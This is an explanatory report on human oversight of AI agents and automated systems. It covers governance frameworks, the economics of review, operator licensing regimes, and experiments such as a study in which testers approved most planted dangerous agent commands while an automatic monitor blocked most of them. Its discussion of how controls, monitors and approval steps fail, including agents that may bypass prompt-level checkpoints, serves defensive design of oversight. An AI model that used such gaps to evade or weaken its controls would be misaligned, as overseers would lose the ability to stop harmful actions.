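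*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions might have plenty of power, knowledge and self-control but use them to reject qualified applicants. More ordinary conflicts arise when one person has competing duties. The hiring manager in the Dagstuhl example has to fill posts quickly but also check that the program treats applicants fairly, which takes time.

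Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions are also the conditions for being morally responsible for an outcome. On this account, an overseer who had no usable stop button or couldn't have known about the danger was not morally responsible for the accident, even if their employer had given them that responsibility in their job description.

Some experimental evidence fits this view. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the drone's crash than those who had one. This result concerns how people felt about their role, so it doesn't establish that a meaningful choice makes them better at preventing crashes.

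The four conditions are hard to test as a theory, because after any missed error one can say that the overseer must have known too little. They are more useful for diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which an organisation can at least try to measure. If the results are poor, the organisation can check the four conditions for possible causes.

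They also help predict the side effects of a rule. Sterz and colleagues note that holding overseers accountable may make them more attentive, but that a duty to file a report after every override may discourage them from overriding at all. Selecting cases for review can improve epistemic access by giving people fewer files to understand. Showing overseers the AI's answer only after they have formed their own view can prevent it from influencing them, though this takes longer.

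*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) offers some support for checking selected cases. In four workshops, computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses, and they wanted a clearer account of their responsibilities. The workshops were small and explored what people wanted from an interface, so they don't show how many more errors selective checking would catch.

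### What voluntary guidance recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists desirable outcomes, several of which concern intervention. Organisations should document roles and lines of communication, and distinguish the roles people have in using and overseeing AI. They should define, assess and document their oversight processes and the proficiency of their operators. Their safety metrics should include response times when a system fails. Staff should also understand who is responsible for bypassing or deactivating a system that departs from its intended use, an outcome myctrl.tools reproduces as *MANAGE-2.4*.

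The Core doesn't specify which actions need a person's approval, how quickly anyone must respond, or how to assess an oversight process. The wholesaler could arguably satisfy it either by running monthly fraud drills or by having a manager reread the procedure once a year. NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions, which it describes as voluntary and not a checklist. NIST is revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards.

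ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers AI management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. An organisation can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard, but NIST's framework has no such certification. When NIST compared its framework with the standard's final draft, it matched its own outcome on periodic reviews and clear roles to the ISO clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. Approval checkpoints would therefore depend largely on the risks an organisation identifies. Like ISO's other management standards, ISO/IEC 42001 requires competent staff, internal audits and management reviews. An auditor could confirm that the wholesaler has a procedure for holding suspicious payments and follows it, without finding out whether its clerks can recognise a fraudulent payment.

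Singapore's framework for AI agents is much more specific. The country's digital ministry (MDDI) announced its launch in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In May, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a new version that drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as making payments. It also recommends approval when an agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own checkpoints, for example on purchases above a certain amount.

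The framework also covers how to ask for approval. A request should be short and make the risk clear. A person reviewing a complicated plan may do better to edit it than to accept or reject it whole. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require written reasons for both approval and rejection. This partly addresses the problem Sterz and colleagues identified, that overseers can avoid paperwork by letting the agent continue.

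IMDA is unusual in recommending regular audits of the people who oversee agents. An organisation should track how often these people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. Few overrides may suggest rubber-stamping, and very fast responses may suggest fatigue or automation bias. Auditors can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. These are only warning signs, so an organisation would still need to check whether the decisions were right.

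IMDA suggests deciding in advance how to respond to each alarm. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may halt the agent until someone has looked at it. For a catastrophic failure, the organisation needs a way to terminate the agent and a fallback for its work. If an agent needs approval and nobody can be reached, the system should refuse the action. The organisation should also protect its logs from deletion, since the records investigators will need most are those of failures.

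A written checkpoint doesn't help if the agent can bypass it, so IMDA prefers controls in the surrounding software to instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent may not follow. Before deployment, the organisation should test whether the controls block forbidden actions and whether the agent asks for approval when it should. The wholesaler could tell a test agent to pay a new account and check that the controls stop the payment.

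### How many reviewers a framework needs

Suppose, using invented figures, that the wholesaler's agents take 6,000 actions a day. Reviewing each action for one minute would take 100 hours a day, which requires about 17 people each reviewing for six hours. If a program instead picks out the riskiest 3%, people review only 180 actions. At four minutes each, that takes 12 hours a day, or two reviewers.

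Two reviewers is the minimum, and it is enough only if cases arrive evenly and nobody is ill. If 60 of the 180 cases arrive in one hour at the end of the month, two people can clear only 30 of them in that time. The framework has to specify whether the other 30 wait or go ahead. Keeping one reviewer on duty day and night would take 168 hours a week, or about six people working 30 hours each, even if there was little to review at night.

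Selective review also leaves 5,820 actions a day that nobody sees. If the program that ranks the actions doesn't recognise a new kind of fraud, the reviewers won't see it. Checking a small random sample of the low-ranked actions would give some idea of what the program misses.

Whether a review is worth its cost depends on four quantities. It pays when

*p × d × L > c*

where *p* is the chance that an action is harmful, *d* is the catch rate, *L* is the loss from a harmful action, and *c* is the cost of a review. Suppose that one in 500 of the selected actions is harmful (*p* = 0.002), the loss is $50,000, and four minutes of a reviewer's time costs $4. With a catch rate of 0.6, each review prevents an average loss of $60. With a catch rate of 0.05, it prevents only $5, which barely covers the cost. The break-even catch rate is 0.04. A reviewer's catch rate may also fall over a long session,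 so later reviews may be worth less than earlier ones.

Over a day, 180 reviews cost $720 and prevent $10,800 of expected losses at the higher catch rate, or $900 at the lower one. The actions selected for review include about one harmful action every three days, so even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them. When harm is this rare, an organisation can't tell from a low override rate whether its reviewers are careful or inattentive.

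An organisation could estimate how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the real cases, with a separate block to keep the fake payments from going out. Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%.

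The simple formula leaves out the cost of blocking legitimate actions. If reviewers block 5% of them, at a cost of $100 each in late fees and extra work, the average review costs about $5 more. The net benefit then falls from $56 to $51 at a catch rate of 0.6, and from $1 to a loss of about $4 at a catch rate of 0.05.

The same formula can justify not reviewing some actions. At a catch rate of 0.6, a one-minute review that costs $1 pays for itself only if at least one action in 30,000 would cause a $50,000 loss. The wholesaler could estimate that rate from past records. A hospital would find this harder, because its losses include injuries and deaths with no agreed price, and its estimate of the chance of a rare disaster may be little more than a guess.

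### Acting before the harm is done

A review that looks worthwhile may still come too late. An intervention can prevent harm only if detecting the problem, deciding what to do and acting take less time in total than the harm takes to happen. Suppose an alarm sounds 30 seconds after an agent starts a suspicious payment. The clerk takes three minutes to read the case and ten seconds to freeze the payment, so the freeze comes three minutes and 40 seconds after the payment started. That is fast enough if the company sends its payments in a batch at six o'clock, but too slow if each transfer becomes final within ten seconds.

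Delaying the harm with a hold is usually better than telling the clerk to hurry, which would save some time but leave the clerk less time to understand the case. The company can queue payments until the evening, delay outgoing emails by a few minutes, or move deleted files to a folder from which staff can recover them. If the company can't delay the action, it needs an automatic block or a person's approval beforehand.

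A framework's response time should allow for slow responses as well as typical ones. If the duty clerk usually answers within two minutes but takes a 30-minute lunch break, an agent can cause damage for 30 minutes unless someone else is covering. An unannounced drill at night or during a holiday can show whether the phone number still works, whether the person who answers has permission to stop the agents, and how long a rollback takes. It can also show whether stopping is safe, since other work may depend on the system.

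### Choosing between prior approval and supervision by exception

The best argument for prior approval is that an action doesn't happen until a person agrees to it. The reviewer doesn't have to notice an alarm or stop the system in time, and nobody has to undo a rejected action. Prior approval suits actions that are rare, hard to reverse and easy for the reviewer to understand.

Prior approval works badly for frequent actions because it slows work down and encourages approval fatigue. It is also a weak safeguard when reviewers can't judge what they are approving. IMDA warns of this problem among people who use agents to write software but lack the expertise to check it. These users need a qualified reviewer, automatic tests, or an agent with fewer permissions.

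Supervision by exception lets a few people oversee a large volume of work and spend longer on the cases that matter. It suits actions that are common, low-risk and easy to undo, provided someone will notice mistakes in time. Its main weakness is that when the system fails to raise an alarm, operators see the same thing as when nothing is wrong. Operators also get too little practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

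Organisations can sort actions by how bad a mistake would be, whether they can reverse the action, and whether a person can realistically review it. Dayos, a business software company whose experience appears in IMDA's framework, used these questions to divide its internal IT requests into three groups. An agent handles 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, though the employee who made the request confirms the result and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. Another 30%, such as repairs to failed connections between programs, need an engineer's approval. The agent isn't allowed to work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new software releases. Dayos reports lower licensing costs but no error rates, so the method seems sensible, but the account doesn't show how well it works.

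Applied to the invented wholesaler, the same questions might produce the following rules:

| Agent's action | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Supervision by exception, with an alarm for unusual access | Frequent, and changes nothing |
| Correct a supplier's address | Supervision by exception, with random checks | Staff can easily change it back |
| Pay a regular supplier the usual amount | Supervision by exception, with a hold until evening | Frequent, and the hold leaves time to act |
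| Change a supplier's bank details | Prior approval after a phone call | Rare, and a mistake may be permanent |
| Increase an agent's own payment limit | Forbidden to agents | Would weaken the other controls |

These categories can change with the circumstances. CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, lets users permanently approve a type of command for a project, which reduces the number of requests. But according to IMDA, it can ask for approval again if a later command of the same type looks suspicious. For example, a user may have allowed it to download documentation, but it later tries to download a page and write a file in the same command. This safeguard depends on how well the program detects suspicious commands, but it is more sensible than treating a past approval as valid for anything similar.

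Prior approval becomes more attractive when an agent deals with other organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish systems that one organisation controls from shared platforms and the open internet, where no single organisation can stop everything. If the wholesaler's agent places a mistaken order with a supplier's agent, the wholesaler can shut down its own agent a minute later, but the order may already have reached a warehouse and set off further purchases. The wholesaler then needs the supplier's cooperation to undo it. Its framework should therefore treat an order as irreversible unless the contract allows cancellation, and should include the phone number of someone at the supplier who can stop an order.

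## Who trains and licenses human operators

A company can name someone to stop its AI system without knowing whether that person would do it well. In many industries, the employer trains operators and certifies that they are ready. In others, operators need a personal licence from the government, which they can lose if they do the work badly. The rules for people who intervene in automated systems range from no requirements to a federal examination in a simulated control room.

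### Reactor operators in the United States

Nuclear power has some of the strictest rules. Apart from supervised trainees, nobody may work the controls of an American commercial reactor without a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. Under Part 55 of the NRC's regulations, a reactor operator may work the controls, and a senior operator may also direct others who do.

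The plant's owner trains the candidates, often for a year and a half or more. It then certifies to the NRC that they have completed the training and that the plant needs them. By then, each candidate must have made at least five significant control changes that affect the reactor, either on the real plant or on a simulator.

Candidates take a written exam and an operating test. The written exam covers reactor physics and the plant's systems and procedures, and the usual pass mark is 80%. The owner may write the questions, but the NRC must approve them. For the operating test, an examiner questions the candidate in the plant and watches them on a simulator that behaves like that plant in both normal operation and accidents. Candidates have to interpret alarms, correct faults, shut the reactor down safely and work in a control-room team. Someone who fails must wait two months before applying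 again. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after any later one.

A licence lasts six years, but to keep using it, operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to the controls. The owner runs a requalification programme in cycles of up to two years, with a written exam each cycle and an operating test every year. A doctor examines each operator every two years, and operators must take part in drug and alcohol testing.

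The simulator tests fit Bainbridge's advice on keeping operators in practice. A minimum number of shifts would not be enough by itself, because a reactor can run at steady power for months and an operator learns very little about accidents from five quiet shifts.

These requirements applied in 2025. A presidential order that May directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, so the details may change.

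An NRC licence also gives senior operators authority in an emergency. A plant's staff may depart from the conditions of the plant's own licence if they must do so immediately to protect the public, but at least one licensed senior operator has to approve it. Few people who oversee AI have a written legal power to set aside the ordinary rules when safety requires it.

The NRC can fine the company, and it can suspend or revoke an individual operator's licence. The licence also expires if the operator leaves the company or the company decides that the operator no longer needs it. An operator who angers a manager could therefore lose both the job and the licence, although federal law forbids plants from punishing workers for raising safety concerns.

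### Reactors that need less from their operators

The NRC now has a second set of rules, for advanced reactors. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported in March 2026 that the commission had finalised them, well ahead of the end-of-2027 deadline. The rules are optional and took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* (2026).

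Part 53 creates a category of "generally licensed reactor operators". Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that certain plants may use them, particularly those that do not rely on people for core safety functions. In American nuclear law, a general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions, so nobody has to apply individually. Under the NRC's 2024 proposal, the plant's owner would train and examine these operators through a programme that the NRC had approved.

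The reasoning is that an incompetent operator is much less dangerous if the reactor shuts down and cools itself even when everyone leaves the control room. That seems right, provided the designers have correctly predicted how the reactor will behave. For such reactors, Part 53 therefore shifts much of the burden of proving safety from the operator's exam to the engineering review, but it does not do so for plants whose safety depends on people.

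### Remote drivers in Germany

A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates a vehicle from a distance. Germany has had a national regulation for this work since 1 December 2025, on a five-year trial basis. *Germany*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists the requirements for drivers. They must be at least 21, have held a licence for that class of vehicle for at least three years, and complete special training in remote control. They must also be as fit for the work as people who drive passengers for a living. Anyone with more than three points in Germany's register of traffic offences is automatically unsuitable, even if they can show evidence of good driving.

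The state tests people on ordinary driving but does not appear to set a separate exam in remote driving. The vehicle's keeper, meaning the person or company that runs it, is responsible for training remote drivers and must employ them directly. Bird & Bird point out that the direct employment rule excludes some promising businesses, such as a chauffeur service that takes over private cars on request. The rule also makes it harder for a vehicle company to blame a contractor for bad training.

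The German Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's draft *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), from which the final regulation developed, proposed that a keeper applying to use a particular area would have to name its remote drivers and show that it had enough qualified ones. The keeper would also have to submit the drivers' employment contracts, dates of birth, driving licences and proof of training. An official could complete these checks from documents alone, without seeing anybody drive.

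The draft also required each keeper to have an independent research project study the effects of remote driving on traffic and on the remote drivers, with a final report after 36 months. If the projects are done well, they may give Germany better evidence of what remote drivers need to know than it had when it wrote the entry requirements.

German law treats remote drivers as the driver of a vehicle while they control it. This makes it clear who must obey the speed limit, but it also gives remote drivers duties they can't perform. A driver must set up a warning triangle at a safe distance after a breakdown and wait at the scene after an accident. Bird & Bird note that the regulation does not adapt these duties to someone in a control centre many kilometres away.

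### California's drivers and assistants

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. Some provisions applied at once and others would follow in stages, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants, who only advise the vehicle.

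California DMV's *Express Terms* requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to apply for a DMV permit for each remote driver by name. The driver must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one penalty point and no at-fault accident that injured or killed anyone. The driver must also have had no conviction for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs in the past ten years. The company must enrol the driver in a DMV programme that alerts employers to changes in a driving record.

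The company has to train and assess remote drivers on the automated driving system, the escalation process and the tools they will use. It then certifies them separately for each type of task and keeps a current list of who may do which tasks. If it changes the training course significantly, it must send the DMV the new outline within ten business days. There is no minimum number of training hours, and no required pass mark or simulator.

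The same document requires test drivers, who sit in the vehicle and take over when something goes wrong, to practice recovering from hazardous situations during their training. The training requirements for remote drivers do not explicitly mention such practice, although remote drivers have to recover from hazards through a camera feed and a delayed connection. A careful company would presumably include it anyway.

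The DMV originally proposed a permit for remote assistants as well. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains why it dropped the proposal. The permit was meant to help the DMV monitor driving records, and companies had objected that assistants do not drive. The DMV also accepted that individual permits would be an unnecessary burden because assistants join and leave companies often. Some official summaries of the rules can be read as saying that assistants still need permits or that companies must name them to the DMV, but the statement explicitly says that the DMV removed the permit.

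An assistant now needs a valid driving licence and the company's certification for each type of request. The required training covers the same broad topics as training for remote drivers. Assistants must be able to immobilise a vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop in its path, and by definition they can give it new goals. If an assistant wrongly tells a car that it may pass a fallen cable, the car may drive into danger even though it still controls its own steering.

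The DMV's first reason for dropping the permit is sound, because a driving record doesn't reveal much about how someone will respond when a car needs help. High turnover is a weaker reason. It makes individual permits more expensive, but it also means that many assistants are new at any given time, so an outside check on their training would be more useful.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out a gap in the limits on remote drivers' hours. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working period. Remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no such limit, even though ordinary taxi drivers in California may not drive more than 12 hours in a day without a six-hour break. Companies must describe how they will prevent fatigue among remote drivers, but they can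 choose their own methods.

California mostly holds the company responsible. When a police officer sees a driverless car break a traffic law, the officer can issue a notice to the manufacturer. The California State Assembly notes that the notice has no specified penalty, whereas a human driver would face a fine and might eventually lose their licence. The notice also has to confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged, so it is poorly suited to cases where a remote driver was steering. The DMV can take stronger measures, such as reducing a company's fleet, restricting its hours or area, requiring a person in the vehicle, or suspending or revoking its permit.

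Some of California's rules set staffing requirements without addressing individual skill. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, using staff who know the vehicle's situation. An inspector can check this by calling. That is a good test of staffing, but staff who answer promptly can still give bad instructions.

Few American states regulate human operators in as much detail as California does. A North Carolina survey of 13 states and the District of Columbia found few requirements for remote operators.

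### The Swiss proposal for graded certificates

Switzerland has allowed driverless vehicles on approved routes since March 2025 if an operator in Switzerland monitors them in real time. The Swiss roads office published a study of minimum requirements for these operators. Roland Scherwey and Raphael Murri, who led the study, told Sauvain in *When no one is behind the wheel* that the country had no single training course required by law, and called for a mandatory certificate.

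One study distinguishes five levels of remote operation. At the lowest level, an operator watches several vehicles without intervening. At the next two, the operator helps one vehicle at a time with a decision, such as whether to take another route. At the highest two, the operator drives the vehicle, either from a control centre or by remote control at the scene. The study recommends a different certificate for each level, with simulated emergencies, instruction in the law, and training in handling stress and making decisions under uncertainty. Operators would take refresher courses and renew their certification at intervals.

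The study's own driving trials show why someone with an ordinary licence might need further training. The delay between the vehicle and the control centre means that the vehicle travels some distance before it responds. In metres, that distance is

*d = v × t*

where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *t* is the delay in seconds. At 6 km/h, the top speed in the trials, a delay of 850 milliseconds amounts to about 1.4 metres. Operators judged this practicable, and they could still manoeuvre with delays of 1,000 to 1,250 milliseconds if they concentrated harder. At 80 km/h, the German speed limit for remote driving, 850 milliseconds would amount to about 19 metres. Germany requires low delays for this reason, and no amount of training would make 19 metres safe in traffic.

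Graded certificates make sense because monitoring and steering require different skills. Monitoring does not necessarily need the least training, even though the study treats it as the level with no active intervention. An operator watching several vehicles that are operating normally has to notice the one that is about to develop a problem, and Bainbridge thought people did this kind of monitoring badly.

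### Drones and ships

American drone rules are moving from licensing the person towards licensing the company. Under the existing Part 107, the pilot of a small commercial drone must pass a knowledge test to get a personal certificate and take refresher training every two years. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a new Part 108 for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. The company would need an FAA permit or certificate and would name a supervisor responsible for its operations. The people who monitor the flights and step in when necessary would not need pilot certificates, but the company would have to make sure they were competent. The proposal assumes highly automated drones that nobody flies by hand.

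Shipping has kept closer to personal responsibility. In 2023, a working group of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, however automated it is. The master might not need to be on board but should have the means to intervene when necessary. The agreement leaves open what a master on land should have to learn. A traditional career at sea may involve more training than the job needs and be the wrong preparation for parts of it.

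| Job | Who approves the person | Training and tests | How the person loses the role | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor operator under Part 55 | The NRC | Written exam, plant-specific simulator, yearly operating test | Revocation, ill health or leaving the employer | The operator and the company |
| German remote driver | The vehicle's keeper, within state rules | Ordinary driving licence, then special training | Too many penalty points or leaving the employer | The driver while driving; the keeper for training and operation |
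| Californian remote driver | The DMV and the company | Driving licence and record, then company tests for each task | The company must remove anyone no longer eligible | Mainly the company |
| Californian remote assistant | The company | Driving licence, then company tests for each type of request | The company must remove anyone no longer eligible | The company |
| Drone overseer under the proposed Part 108 | The company | Company training | The company's decision | The company |

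### Overseers of hiring, credit and medical AI

People who oversee AI in offices and hospitals usually need no licence for that part of their work. None of the general AI and privacy laws compared earlier requires one, and even under the EU's AI Act, deployers will mostly judge their overseers' competence themselves.

Many human operators of AI systems are licensed in another profession. A radiologist who checks an AI program's reading of a scan, for example, has passed demanding medical exams and can read the scan without the program, which is a real safeguard. But those exams were designed mainly to test whether a doctor can find a bleed. They give little indication of whether the same doctor would overrule a program that missed the bleed and reported high confidence in its reading.

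Licensing in lending is further from the nuclear model. American states license many of the people who arrange mortgages. Applicants must take at least 20 hours of courses and pass a test, and licence holders must take more courses every year. The courses mostly cover lending law and ethics. An underwriter, who decides whether to approve the loan and may check an algorithm's recommendation, generally needs no personal licence if employed by the lender. A recruiter who reviews an AI ranking of job applicants usually needs no licence.

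One private qualification is the certificate in AI governance that the International Association of Privacy Professionals, a membership body, has offered since 2024. Candidates take a multiple-choice exam on subjects such as AI law and risk management. The certificate is useful for someone who writes an organisation's rules, but a recruiter could pass the exam and still fail to notice that a program had mistaken a career break for a lack of experience.

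### What a licence could add

The simplest argument for licensing overseers is that it sets a tested minimum of competence. An employer may believe its reviewers are competent because they have attended a course and nothing has gone wrong. An exam could test this, for example by checking whether they catch wrong AI recommendations planted in a set of old job applications.

Suppose there are 20 wrong recommendations among the cases, and a candidate must catch at least 16 to pass. If the errors are equally hard and the catches are independent, someone with a true catch rate of 90% would pass about 96% of the time, while someone with a rate of 60% would pass about 5% of the time. Even a short exam like this can usefully separate strong candidates from weak ones, but results near the borderline would depend heavily on luck. Someone with a true rate of 80% would fail more than a third of the time.

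Retakes weaken the exam because, with five attempts, the 60% candidate would have about a 23% chance of passing at least once without improving. The NRC sensibly makes candidates wait longer between successive attempts. The exam would also need plenty of correct recommendations, with a penalty for rejecting them, because otherwise a candidate could catch all 20 errors and pass by rejecting everything.

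An outside examiner also has less reason to be lenient. A company that is short of overseers can save money by passing trainees quickly, and it may not want to find out which of them can't do the job. California's permit does little about this because the state checks the driving record but leaves the company to judge whether the person can do the work.

An overseer who could lose a licence may find it easier to resist pressure. A clerk told to approve a doubtful payment can only object that it seems wrong, whereas a licensed clerk could credibly add that approving it might end their career. This works best when the licence belongs to the person, as a driving licence does. If it expires with the job, as a reactor operator's does, the employer can also threaten to end it by dismissing them. Any licence for AI overseers should probably remain valid after a change of employer and come with protection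 against dismissal for stopping a system in good faith.

### Why licensing might fail

AI products change much faster than reactors. A nuclear plant can run for decades, so it is worth building a simulator and training people on it for more than a year. The provider of an office AI system might replace the model several times in the same period. An overseer who had learned the old model's typical mistakes could then be looking for the wrong ones.

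This is a strong argument against a state exam on each product, but not against all licensing. Airline pilots hold a general licence and a separate qualification for each type of large aircraft. A general licence for overseers could test skills that do not go out of date quickly, such as checking a claim against its source, recognising when a case is beyond one's competence, and stopping a system safely. The employer would then certify the person for a particular system, as in California, and recertify them after a major change.

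The cost of training depends heavily on how long people stay. If a licence takes 200 hours of training and an overseer works 1,600 hours a year, training takes up 2.5% of working time for someone who stays five years and 25% for someone who leaves after six months. The DMV's concern about turnover among remote assistants is therefore reasonable for a long course, but a ten-hour course with an exam would cost employers very little even if staff left early.

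A costly licence could also reduce the quality of oversight. If few people qualify, an organisation may give each of them more cases, and a well-trained overseer with 15 seconds per case may catch fewer errors than an average one with two minutes. Regulators who required a licence would also need to limit overseers' workloads, much as they limit truck drivers' hours.

Passing an exam may give others too much confidence in an operator. Candidates know that the exam contains errors for them to find and that someone is watching them. At work, they may see hundreds of correct outputs before a harmful one, which may appear when they are tired and have a queue waiting. The exam measures how well people perform when they are trying hard, which is probably better than how they usually perform. Licensing might also create a new excuse of the kind Green described, because saying that a licensed professional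 approved an output would be a better defence than saying that a person did, even if the professional had no real chance of noticing the problem.

Licensing also tends to shift blame towards the licence holder. German law, for example, requires a remote driver to put out a warning triangle, which is harmless because everyone can see that the duty is impossible. It is harder to see that a reviewer had too little time or that the display hid the relevant fact. A fair licensing system would have to let overseers refuse unsafe working conditions, and would investigate the employer whenever it investigated an overseer.

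The licensing regimes offer little evidence of how much harm licensing prevents. Reactors differ from hiring programs in their engineering, staffing and inspections as well as in their operators' exams, so we can't determine how much the exams contribute to a good nuclear safety record. German and Californian remote-driving rules are too new to compare.

One sensible way to decide who needs the strictest checks is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Part 53 relaxes personal licensing for reactors that stay safe without human action. A driverless car that stops and waits when its assistant fails to answer is also fairly safe in most places, though not on a railway crossing. By this test, AI in offices looks riskier than its light regulation implies. If nobody corrects a hiring program that wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant stays rejected and may never learn why.

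One rejected job application does far less harm than a reactor accident, so training recruiters for 18 months would be excessive. A short independent exam, with new cases each year, would be more proportionate. It could begin as a voluntary qualification that deployers cite as evidence of competence. Regulators could then make it compulsory for particular jobs if people who passed caught more errors at work than people who failed.

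## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous command when a coding agent asks them to approve it. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

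The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

### What the testers added to the automatic check

An organisation might still want a person as well as the automatic check, if the person catches what the check misses. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped only six that the check allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

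| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The total is 937 (89.0%) with the check alone, 143 with the testers alone, and 943 (89.6%) with both.

The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that got past the check, or about 5%. If their success had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. A reviewer's overall catch rate can therefore overstate how useful they are as a second line of defence.

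The difference can decide whether a review is worth paying for. In the earlier wholesaler example, one in 500 selected actions was harmful, each harmful action cost $50,000, and each review cost $4. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the harmful actions would prevent an average loss of $13.60 per review. If an automatic check had already removed 89% of the harmful actions, and the reviewer caught 5% of the rest, each review would prevent an average loss of less than 60 cents. The costs are invented, and a tester who clicks "approve" within seconds costs much less than $4, but the value of the human review falls by the same proportion whatever the review costs.

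The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked quickly all along.

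Fatigue also accounts for only a small part of the problem. If every tester had done as well as testers did early in a session, they would have stopped about 179 commands, and 874 would still have gone through.

The experiment has several other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Programmers protecting years of their own work might read more carefully, although the company's real users approve 97% of permission requests, most of which are probably safe. The article also doesn't report how often the testers or the check blocked safe commands during the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have a perfect catch rate.

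Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This may be good advice, because someone reviewing one important change has more reason to read it than someone answering a fiftieth routine request. The experiment did not test how well people review a single important change.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased program

Discrimination can be harder to see than the danger in a command that deletes a database, because each decision may look reasonable on its own. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory program if they knew about the problem. The experiment involved 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

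The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood in for work. They also received a simulated loan equivalent to €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back.

Programs trained on these results predicted which applicants would do well. The "generic" programs used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" programs left out gender and nationality. The professionals then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. One group of 460 had no AI, another of 474 saw a fair program's grades, and a third of 477 saw a generic program's grades. The researchers told the third group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

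Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair program removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. The generic program, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, led the professionals to discriminate against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair program than the generic one, so neither the warning nor having a human make the decision prevented the discrimination.

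The professionals often ignored the programs' advice. When a program graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more money by following either program in every case. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice, rather than automation bias. The advice still reversed the direction of gender discrimination.

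Employers' norms may help explain why. The researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and held small workshops with them. The volunteers saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a program. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, makes such guidance one of its main recommendations.

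The experiment had thirteen volunteers, which is enough to suggest an explanation but too few to establish how common it is. It also didn't assign groups different company policies, so it didn't measure how much an employer's norms change decisions. A follow-up could measure this by telling half the professionals that their company rewards them for questioning the program.

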